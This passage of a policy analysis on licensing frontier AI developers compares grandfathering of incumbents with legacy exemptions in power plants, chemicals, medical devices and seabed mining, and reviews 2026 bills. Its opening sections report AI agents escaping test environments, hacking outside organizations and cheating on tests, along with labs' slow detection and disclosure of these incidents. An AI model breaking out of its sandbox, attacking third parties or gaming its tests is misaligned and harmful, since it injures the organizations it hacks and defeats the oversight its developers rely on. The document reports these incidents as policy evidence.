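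Other incumbents then reported their own incidents, listed in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. All three developers traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

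The companies responded differently. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, published their findings, and notified more than 100 organizations its agents might have affected. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, and postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. These actions are signs that an incumbent can investigate itself and stop work when necessary.

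The incumbents' delays in noticing and disclosing incidents are less reassuring. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics website on June 18, but the public learned of it only 14 weeks later, from the prime minister. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. A former OpenAI safety worker writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that Anthropic and Meta hadn't noticed their incidents until OpenAI's became public. He gives OpenAI credit for starting the outside investigation but says the company limited its scope too much.

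California went further on November 16, when its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The complaint also says that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes on September 20, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

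These incidents weaken the claim that incumbents are easier to supervise, since the companies themselves often failed to see what their agents were doing. They don't refute it, because no authority had inspectors at these companies with the power to stop a training run. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the US government's informal approval of new models in 2026, but that approval concerned their release. Officials can at least examine an incumbent's records from past years. But a smaller newcomer may have fewer agents to watch, and a cap of five gives officials five developers to supervise under either rule.

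A few large companies may also fail for the same reason. One outside testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of the test environment. Irregular said that Meta's incident involved the same problem with the environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Inspectors who looked at each developer separately could miss a weakness that several of them share through a contractor.

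### Why silence is weak evidence

A developer that has reported incidents is hard to compare with one that has reported none. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000 runs. A newcomer with the same rate that had done only 1,000 runs would have about a 2 percent chance of having an incident to report. Even if its rate were ten times as high, the chance would be only about 19 percent. Its clean record would therefore be almost no evidence that its methods were safer. A less capable model might also have a clean record because it tried to break out and failed.

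Companies in different countries also disclose under different rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Technical papers from Chinese developers in 2026 do describe agents that cheated and tried to escape their tests. The company's managers and the officials above them decide whether a serious incident would appear in such a paper.

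Nobody has a reliable count of the incumbents' security incidents either. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that developers and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them undisclosed, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. Some are ordinary tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave.

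If a licensing authority scored applicants by their number of reported incidents, it would punish the company that searched its records most thoroughly. It would do better to ask who discovered each incident, how soon the company told the victims, and what it changed afterward. Concealing an incident should count against an applicant more than having one. Officials could also give every applicant's model the same tests in the same secure environment, so that a newcomer wouldn't need years of operation to show how its model behaves.

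### Old power plants, chemicals and medical devices

Incumbents might have more expertise than newcomers but still become less safe if the law exempted them from new standards. Legacy exemptions in other industries give some idea of what to expect.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 made it attractive to keep old power plants running. In 2012 GAO used 2010 data to compare fossil-fuel generating units that started operating by 1978 with newer ones. The older units produced 45 percent of the electricity but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide, which harms people's lungs. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity as the newer ones.

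That comparison doesn't show how much of the pollution the exemption caused, since some old plants would have stayed open anyway. In a 1993 study of 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of a utility's equipment by about three years. But they found no statistically significant effect of that extra age on emissions. So there is stronger evidence that the exemption kept old equipment in use than that it increased pollution, at least in its early years.

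With chemicals, the exemption mainly kept regulators from learning whether existing products were safe. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without first showing that they were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests or restrict a chemical, but it had to justify doing so. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of these chemicals and had restricted only five. By contrast, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500, or about 11 percent, of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted for review.

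These figures count regulators' actions, not the number of people chemicals harmed. The law also didn't require companies to test every new chemical. For asbestos, the burden of proof was on the EPA. The agency banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

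Medical devices are the closest parallel to AI. Under a 1976 law, a company can get many new devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That older device may have been cleared the same way, and the chain can lead back to devices sold before 1976, which never had to pass a modern review.

Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that regulators thought could cause serious injury or death. Companies had used the comparison route for 80 of them (71 percent) and the stricter approval process for only 21. But many more devices go through the comparison route, so these numbers don't show that those devices have a higher failure rate.

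A 2023 study by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues found that a medical device was about six times as likely to have the most serious type of recall if the older device it relied on had also had one. This may be partly because similar devices have similar risks, but a full review might catch a shared fault that a comparison with the older device overlooks.

In the best-known case, DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010 after a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. American regulators had cleared the version for total hip replacement without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced that version's ancestry through 95 earlier devices, some of which surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

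An AI authority could create a similar chain if it let a developer show only that each new model was about as safe as its last one. If officials accepted any increase in risk of up to 10 percent as equivalent, the risk could be about 2.6 times as high after ten new models, even though each one passed. The rule would also favor incumbents, because a newcomer has no earlier model to compare against and would have to pass the full test.

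### Europe's extra two years

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a license to train a model, but it gives existing models extra time to comply. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Under Article 111(3), a developer that put a model on the EU market before that date has until August 2, 2027, to bring it into compliance. Among other things, developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

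The EU's AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. OpenAI therefore gets the extra time for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, but not for GPT-5, which it released on August 7. A newcomer that released its first model that week would have had the same duties as OpenAI had for GPT-5. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but would not change this deadline.

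The exemption is much less dangerous than the one for power plants, because it has an end date and AI models become outdated quickly. By August 2027, few customers will still rely on a model from early 2025. But some incomplete records may last longer. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not retrain an old model to correct past actions where this is impossible, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

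The definition of a new model could also cause disputes. The guidelines treat a developer's work on a model after its main training run as work on the same model. An incumbent might argue that a much improved version of a 2024 model is still the 2024 model, and so has until 2027 to comply. American power companies spent years in similar disputes over whether a major renovation was routine maintenance or a change that brought an old plant under the new standards. An AI law could prevent this by ending the exemption whenever further training adds substantially to what a model can do.

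### An automatic license without an exemption

A government can give an incumbent an automatic license and still make it pass every test. Aviation law has long separated the two. The 1938 Act that grandfathered airlines on their existing routes also required them to hold safety certificates for their aircraft and operations. Mark and Scher describe a further division in today's rules, under which the Federal Aviation Administration gives separate approvals for an aircraft's design and for a company to manufacture it.

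For AI, the license would determine which companies may train frontier models, while the tests would determine whether a particular training run could start or continue. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some pending US bills would also require the government to evaluate models regardless of who built them. A failed test would have to stop the work even if the developer's license remained valid. Otherwise the license would in effect exempt its holder from the tests.

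An official who has just licensed four incumbents automatically may hesitate to stop one that fails a safety test a month later, especially if it employs thousands of people and serves hospitals or the military. Having a separate office run the tests would help, as would publishing the standard before anyone knows which companies pass.

The authority will probably not have enough staff to test everyone at once, so it should start with the incumbents, even if their first licenses are only provisional. They run the most capable systems, and their agents have already broken into other organizations' computers. A legacy exemption would send inspectors to newcomers first.

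## How incumbents gain without a grandfather clause

De facto grandfathering occurs when a rule gives every developer the same tests, names no company and sets no cutoff date, but is still easier for incumbents to satisfy. Sometimes incumbents pass more easily because they are safer, and then the rule is working as it should. Newcomers have a fair complaint when being smaller, having fewer contacts in government or arriving later makes the rule harder for them to satisfy than for equally safe incumbents.

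### Fees, assessors, contacts and standards

Suppose the law requires a yearly safety audit that costs $10 million, however large the developer is.

| Developer | Yearly spending on AI | Audit fee as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| Challenger | $500 million | 2% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% |

Fixed fees do the most harm to newcomers when the rule also covers companies far below the frontier. A $10 million fee would hardly affect the leader, but it might make a start-up that spends $50 million a year give up. A company that size isn't going to train a frontier model, though. By Goldstein and Salib's rough figures, training a leading model costs about $1 billion, so the fee would add only 1 percent.

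Delay can cost more than fees. If a newcomer has one model, spends $50 million a month and must wait two months for approval, the wait costs it $100 million before it has sold anything. An incumbent facing the same wait keeps selling its previous model.

Assessors may also be hard to find. Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same outside company for the tests that their models escaped from in 2026, which suggests that few companies do this work. Suppose the government approves three assessors, each able to handle two developers. If the five leading developers sign long contracts, all the newcomers must compete for the one remaining place, and the assessor can charge a high price for it.

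Incumbents also have better access to the officials who write the rules. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week, while Washington was still looking for an approach (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei announced that Anthropic was also releasing a legislative proposal and intended to back it with substantial money. A newcomer with 30 employees probably can't draft a federal law. The incumbents' proposals may still be good, but they will tend to describe safety practices the incumbents already follow.

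### Approval without a licensing law

President Trump's June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

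Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch and that the government had asked for the limited one. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

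The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system and says the framework is voluntary "in name only". It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Companies needed the government's approval only to release a model, not to train one.

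So far the system has not obviously favored incumbents. Both companies it held back were leaders, and their competitors presumably gained some customers. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, so being an incumbent does not guarantee good relations with officials. An approval system that depends on contacts may favor whichever companies the government likes, old or new.

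Secrecy is a bigger problem for newcomers than for incumbents. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. OpenAI can learn what officials want by meeting them. A newcomer that has never dealt with them can't look up the criteria, and may work on a model for a year before learning that the government objects. Publishing the criteria, with any secret test questions removed, would fix much of this with few drawbacks.

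On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it gives the six companies no permission that others lack. It could still help them if Congress or an agency later made its terms binding, because they would already have the required committees and auditors.

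### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed bill of 2026 is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times outside estimates for GPT-4. It sorts these developers into three tiers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

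| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pass through a yearly audit, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

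Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill would license only the assessors. A large developer must register before developing or operating a frontier model, but to register it files a statement about its owners and contacts and pays the fee. The bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because it is unsafe or because the industry already has enough companies.

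Suppose Congress had passed the bill on January 1, 2027. A company that already qualified as large would have until January 1, 2028, to write its plan, hire an auditor and register. A newcomer that first qualified on March 1, 2028, would have only 90 days, until May 30, to do the same, though it could keep training during that time.

The difference is smaller than it looks because a developer can anticipate crossing the thresholds, since few companies spend $1 billion on AI without planning to. The newcomer could also copy its competitors' published plans and read regulations that did not exist when the incumbents' year began. It would mainly struggle to find an auditor with experience in frontier safety and no financial ties to it. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day for a developer of any size, so a newcomer that was 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Congress could solve this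 by giving newcomers a year as well, or by suspending the penalty while a company can show that no qualified auditor is available.

The bill does something like this for the first licensed assessments. The largest developers get a year from the date the government first licenses an assessor with room for a client. A developer that reaches the top tier later gets only 90 days, even if every assessor is full by then. The bill directs GAO to report each year on whether there are enough assessors and what keeps new ones out, but it doesn't call for a similar report on new AI developers.

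Assessors may also prefer established clients. The government must revoke an assessor's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. An assessor with room for one more client might therefore choose a developer whose methods it knows. But a company needs a licensed assessor only if it earns more than $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion in three years, so this would affect a fast-growing challenger such as xAI more than a start-up.

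The thresholds leave safety gaps. Because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not have to publish a plan, hire an auditor or register. Officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them. If a more efficient training method made dangerous models possible below 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. These gaps help newcomers, and they are hard to explain if the bill's purpose was to protect incumbents.

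In all three tiers, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development or use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. A 90-day suspension could ruin a newcomer with one model, while an incumbent with several could keep operating. Still, exempting small companies would make little sense in an emergency.

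The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the informal approvals of 2026 and give a small developer the same right to written reasons as OpenAI. The government might get around this rule by giving another reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### What the other proposals would do

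MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

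That last provision would protect newcomers. The Civil Aeronautics Board took about six years to dismiss World Airways' 1967 application. Under Gottheimer's bill, a newcomer at the back of the queue would wait at most 60 days, if the clock starts when it submits the model. But a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA had too few staff. Government reviewers would also save newcomers from having to find a private assessor, though Congress would have to pay for enough reviewers.

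The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if the computing for its training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newcomer would therefore be exempt until its system had earned that much in a year.

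Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favors an industry regulator. An industry body might know the technology better than the NSA does, and could probably change its standards faster than Congress could change a law. The risk for newcomers depends on who appoints its board and pays its staff. Airlines sit on the board that writes the world's airport slot guidelines, which favor airlines that already hold slots. An AI body run by its largest members might likewise write rules that suit them. Reserving board seats for smaller developers and outsiders would help, and so would letting rejected applicants appeal to a government agency.

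Amodei published five principles on November 30, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Developers should assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and should disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or organizations it licenses, should test frontier models, and the government should be able to block their release, training or internal use.
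3. Outside evaluators should work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit should prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law should moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This goes further than Amodei's essay in June, which proposed letting the government block a model's deployment but not its training. A power to block training is close to a licensing requirement, except that a developer can start unless the government objects, so officials can't keep a newcomer out by ignoring its application. Both proposals call for protection against arbitrary decisions, and the June essay specifically mentions political favoritism.

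None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that take part voluntarily | In force since June |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Signed September 29, unenforceable |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Introduced July 23, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with high training costs and high revenue | Introduced July 23, in committee |
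| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models | Introduced November 10, in committee |
| Hassabis's regulator and Amodei's principles | Frontier developers | Proposals only |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden. Trahan had released only an outline by late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

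The change on state laws might hurt newcomers, because complying with several different laws is another fixed cost, and a large legal department can handle it more easily than a small one. This matters less if the state laws also exempt small developers.

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A professor who spoke to Stanton thinks the administration would veto whatever passed. Based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

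### Is it a cartel?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He and others see a cartel forming, in which a few companies agree on rules their competitors can't meet. This resembles Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic supports have size thresholds, so they burden leading companies, including Anthropic, and spare smaller rivals.

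The FRONTIER Act mostly supports Amodei's argument about cost. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says it is aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at start-ups. The text fits that description, because a company has no duties as a developer until it trains a very large model, and only the largest companies need a licensed assessor. A company that has just entered the middle tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $10 million audit, as in the earlier example, would add about 3 percent. That is annoying but unlikely to keep out a company that could otherwise afford to compete.

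However, Amodei's reply is weaker for the newcomers that matter most to licensing. The June essay proposed mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power, which spares a small rival only while it stays below the frontier. A newcomer that wants to overtake Anthropic has to train a model with similar computing power, unless it finds a much more efficient method. Its first frontier model would then face the same test as Anthropic's, and the company would have less money and fewer staff to handle it. The FRONTIER Act treats such a company better because it also considers revenue and spending.

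Critics have a stronger case that standards favor incumbents. The FRONTIER Act requires each large developer's plan to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, and today's leading developers largely decide what those are. A newcomer with an unusual but equally safe method might have trouble persuading an auditor to accept it. The bill lets applicants for the assessor role propose their own methods, and Congress could similarly let developers show that a different approach works as well.

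The bill's test for the largest developers could also favor the leaders. Under it, a developer's protections against catastrophe are acceptable if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. Suppose two models would each cause $2 billion of expected harm. If one has enough users to produce $5 billion of benefits and the other produces only $1 billion, the first passes and the second fails. A larger user base does create real benefits, but people harmed by a model gain nothing from its popularity. A fixed limit on risk would treat the two developers equally.

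Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to what critics mean by a cartel. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, but Congress could order them all to slow down. The effect on newcomers would depend on how the limit worked. Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on some test of ability and a newcomer's scores 60. If each company may improve by at most 20 percent a year and both do, after three years the leader will score about 173 and the newcomer about 104. The newcomer can't catch up while the leader keeps that pace, however good the newcomer's research is. If the limit instead applies to the best model in the industry, nobody may exceed 120 in the first year, but the newcomer may go straight from 60 to 120.

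The second kind of limit would burden the leaders and help their rivals, as Amodei says regulation should. His proposed waiting period seems to be of this kind, since it would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. The fifth principle, as Stanton reports it, doesn't specify which kind of limit Amodei wants. Discussions of entrenchment should take up that question before audit fees.

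The companies' support for regulation doesn't settle the dispute, because a sincere company and a self-interested one could both support the same bill. The industry also isn't united. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. But CCIA wants a single national rulebook, so it may have had other reasons to stay silent.

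### Why these measures are not a cap

None of these measures limits the number of frontier developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a seventeenth company could register on the same terms as the sixth. De facto grandfathering therefore makes entry slower or more expensive, whereas a capped regime can refuse a qualified newcomer because the licenses have run out. A scarcity rent calculated for five licenses also doesn't apply to these bills, because they set no cap.

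Officials could still create a cap without Congress, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did by rejecting or ignoring every new trunk airline. That would be difficult under the FRONTIER Act, which requires a finding of imminent danger and lets the developer challenge it, and under Gottheimer's bill, which lets the developer proceed if the government doesn't respond. The informal system of 2026 offers newcomers the least protection, because a company that officials kept asking to wait would have no published standard to cite or deadline to enforce.

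A law regulating the industry's pace could also lead to a cap if the government enforced it by limiting the total computing power for frontier training. Officials would have to divide that total among developers. If they based each company's share on its computing use the previous year, they would be grandfathering the incumbents, even if the law never mentioned a license.

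## Licenses that incumbents start with and can lose

A government that caps frontier training can give incumbents the first licenses and make them compete for the next ones. This is a middle course between giving incumbents permanent licenses and making everyone compete on the first day. Legislators can do this by combining provisional licenses, staggered end dates, licenses reserved for newcomers, and limits on how many licenses one company may hold.

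### The same test for everyone

An incumbent with a provisional license would have to pass the same safety test as newcomers to keep training past a set date. Smith proposes that regulators verify safety evaluations at regular intervals during training and again before release, so a developer could lose its license partway through a run. But he warns that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, and that leading developers still discover problems after training. If the test isn't ready by the deadline, officials will have to extend the provisional licenses or use a standard that few people trust.

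The test must also be open to companies that have never trained a frontier model. They have no such model to submit, so a test of finished frontier models would admit only incumbents. Officials could instead examine each applicant's security, smaller models and plan for its next training run, and then inspect the new model during training.

The law must also settle who bears the burden of proof. An incumbent with a provisional license must show that it meets the standard by a set date or lose its permission. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October 2026 would put the burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the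 death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That may be a reasonable rule for stopping a company that needs no license, but applied to license renewals, it would let a careless developer keep its license until disaster was close.

### One license at a time

If every incumbent's license ended on the same day, the government would have to judge all the leading developers at once, and it would be very reluctant to refuse them all. If the end dates were staggered, perhaps one license would open up each year. The holder could apply again but would have no renewal expectancy. A company founded after the law passed could compete for a license within about a year.

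The holder of a fixed-term license has little reason to invest near the end of the term. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, call such a license a "lame duck". The paper was about a band of radio spectrum for which the FCC planned three-year licenses with no assurance of renewal. A company could get two terms in a row at the start, so it could count on six years at most. Industry groups objected that three years was too short to recover the cost of some equipment. In 2018, before selling any of these licenses, the FCC changed them to renewable ten-year licenses.

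AI developers would have less to lose at the end of a term, because their chips have other uses. But a developer that expects to lose its license might rush to train one last model. Inspectors would therefore have to apply the safety test until the license expires, and the license should limit the size of any training run started in its last months.

### What became of the seabed pioneers

A regulator can reserve a license for a newcomer, as Britain did in its 3G auction, and limit holdings to stop incumbents from buying up the rest. Deep-seabed mining has combined grandfathering with reserved places for more than forty years, and its results show how both can go wrong.

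Parts of the ocean floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. By the time countries finished negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, several governments and companies had already paid to explore for them. A resolution adopted with the treaty offered these early investors the status of "pioneer investors". To qualify, most had to have spent at least $30 million by January 1, 1983, while investors from developing countries had two more years. Pioneers received exclusive rights to explore certain areas and priority over most later applicants for permission to mine.

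In return they had to help latecomers. The International Seabed Authority (2024), which regulates mining in international waters, describes the method it still uses for nodules. An applicant from a developed country proposes an area valuable enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. After experts check the estimates, the Authority keeps one part for developing countries or its own future mining company. The applicant can't be sure which part it will get, so it gains little by putting all the best nodules in one part.

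Seven pioneers registered, from India, Japan, the Soviet Union, France, China, South Korea and a group of mostly eastern European states. They contributed more than a million square kilometers to the reserve. A 1994 agreement let them convert their status into 15-year exploration contracts. It also dropped the treaty's limits on production, so a pioneer's priority could no longer shut others out of mining.

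Newcomers entered slowly. Companies first received contracts in reserved areas in 2011, ten years after most of the pioneers signed theirs. By 2024, seven contractors sponsored by developing countries had received about 502,000 square kilometers. By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts in total, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

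Some of these contractors were not really newcomers. China Minmetals received a reserved area because China counts as a developing country, even though another Chinese organization was already a pioneer and had contributed part of that area. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two other contractors, NORI and TOML, but both belong to The Metals Company (TMC), which is listed on the Nasdaq. The two contractors together received almost 30 percent of the reserved seabed allocated by 2024.

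Greenpeace International's *Corporate capture of the deep sea* (2026) presents TMC's access to these areas as part of a corporate playbook. That is somewhat unfair, because Nauru and Tonga could hardly have paid for deep-sea exploration themselves and may earn something from a partner. But if the purpose was to create independent competitors, one company should not have received two of the seven places. An AI authority would face the same problem if a start-up won a reserved license with a leading developer's money, chips and staff. It would have to check who controls each applicant and count companies under common control as one.

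The pioneers' contracts have also lasted much longer than 15 years. The eastern European group, Interoceanmetal, signed in March 2001 and received extensions to 2021 and then 2026. Early in 2026 a commission of the International Seabed Authority (2026) recommended another five years. It accepted that Interoceanmetal had acted in good faith, that reasons beyond its control had delayed its preparations, and that mining was not yet worthwhile. Ocean Mining Intel reports in *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* that the commission considered eight extension requests and recommended six to the Authority's governing council.

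These reasons have some merit, since the Authority has never finished the rules under which anyone could mine. The extensions also did limited harm to newcomers, because more than 800,000 square kilometers of reserved seabed were still available in 2024. But the Authority decides on an extension by judging whether the holder has a good reason for its delay, without considering whether another applicant would do better. Under a cap of five AI licenses, the same test could keep a qualified newcomer out for decades.

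NORI's case shows how hard it can be to refuse an extension. In July 2026 TMC (2026) welcomed orders from an international tribunal that required the Authority to follow due process when investigating NORI and TOML and considering NORI's application for an extension. TMC's chief executive said the two companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars relying on the promise of fair rules. The Authority granted the extension, although Greenpeace International points out that the tribunal had neither ordered one nor found that the Authority had violated NORI's rights.

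TMC has another way to reach the nodules. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC's American subsidiary has applied for US permits covering many of the same areas. The United States never joined the treaty, although the 1982 resolution offered pioneer status to groups that included American companies. A developer that lost its AI license in one country might likewise look for another government willing to grant one.

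### A license with a price on it

Officials could let a better user buy the license at any time instead of choosing an end date. Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, propose a license that never expires. Its holder must declare a price for it, pay the government a percentage of that price every year, and sell the license to anyone who offers the declared price.

At an annual rate of 10 percent, a developer that declares its license to be worth $200 million pays $20 million a year. If it declares $400 million to discourage buyers, it pays $40 million. Declaring too little saves money, but the developer risks losing the license for less than it is worth.

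Whether the holder declares an honest price depends on how likely a sale is. Adding $10 million to the declared price costs the holder another $1 million a year in fees, but brings in $10 million more if someone buys. If there is a 10 percent chance of a sale that year, the expected gain is also $1 million, so the holder has no reason to exaggerate. The holder benefits from declaring more than the license is worth if a sale is more likely than that, and less if it is less likely.

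A higher fee makes licenses easier to buy but weakens investment. Suppose a holder could spend $95 million on improvements that make the license worth $100 million more to any owner. In the simplest version of the model, a 10 percent fee would leave the holder $90 million of that gain, so it would not invest. With a 2.5 percent fee, it would keep $97.5 million and invest. In their 2016 draft *Ownership of the Means of Production*, Weyl and Zhang estimate that a fee of about 2.5 percent is close to ideal for a range of assets and would raise the value those assets create by about 4 percent. Milgrom and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 percent for radio licenses. These numbers come from theory and calibration, not from a working system.

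The design would need two changes for AI licenses. An open right to buy would let a careless developer or a hostile government's front company acquire a license just by paying, so only companies that had already passed the safety test should be allowed to buy. Buyers should be vetted before they make an offer, because otherwise the holder could spend months not knowing whether it would lose its license. The authority would also have to set a minimum fee, because the list of approved buyers would be short, and if nobody on it wanted a license, the holder could declare a tiny price and pay almost nothing.

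The other change is a limit of one license per company. Without it, a system meant to help newcomers would make them easier to remove. In the earlier example of a monopolist and a newcomer, a license was worth 40 to the newcomer and 60 to the monopolist, which wanted to keep the newcomer out. If the newcomer won the license and declared its true value of 40, the monopolist could force it to sell. The newcomer could protect itself only by declaring more than 60 and paying a fee of more than 6 a year instead of 4.

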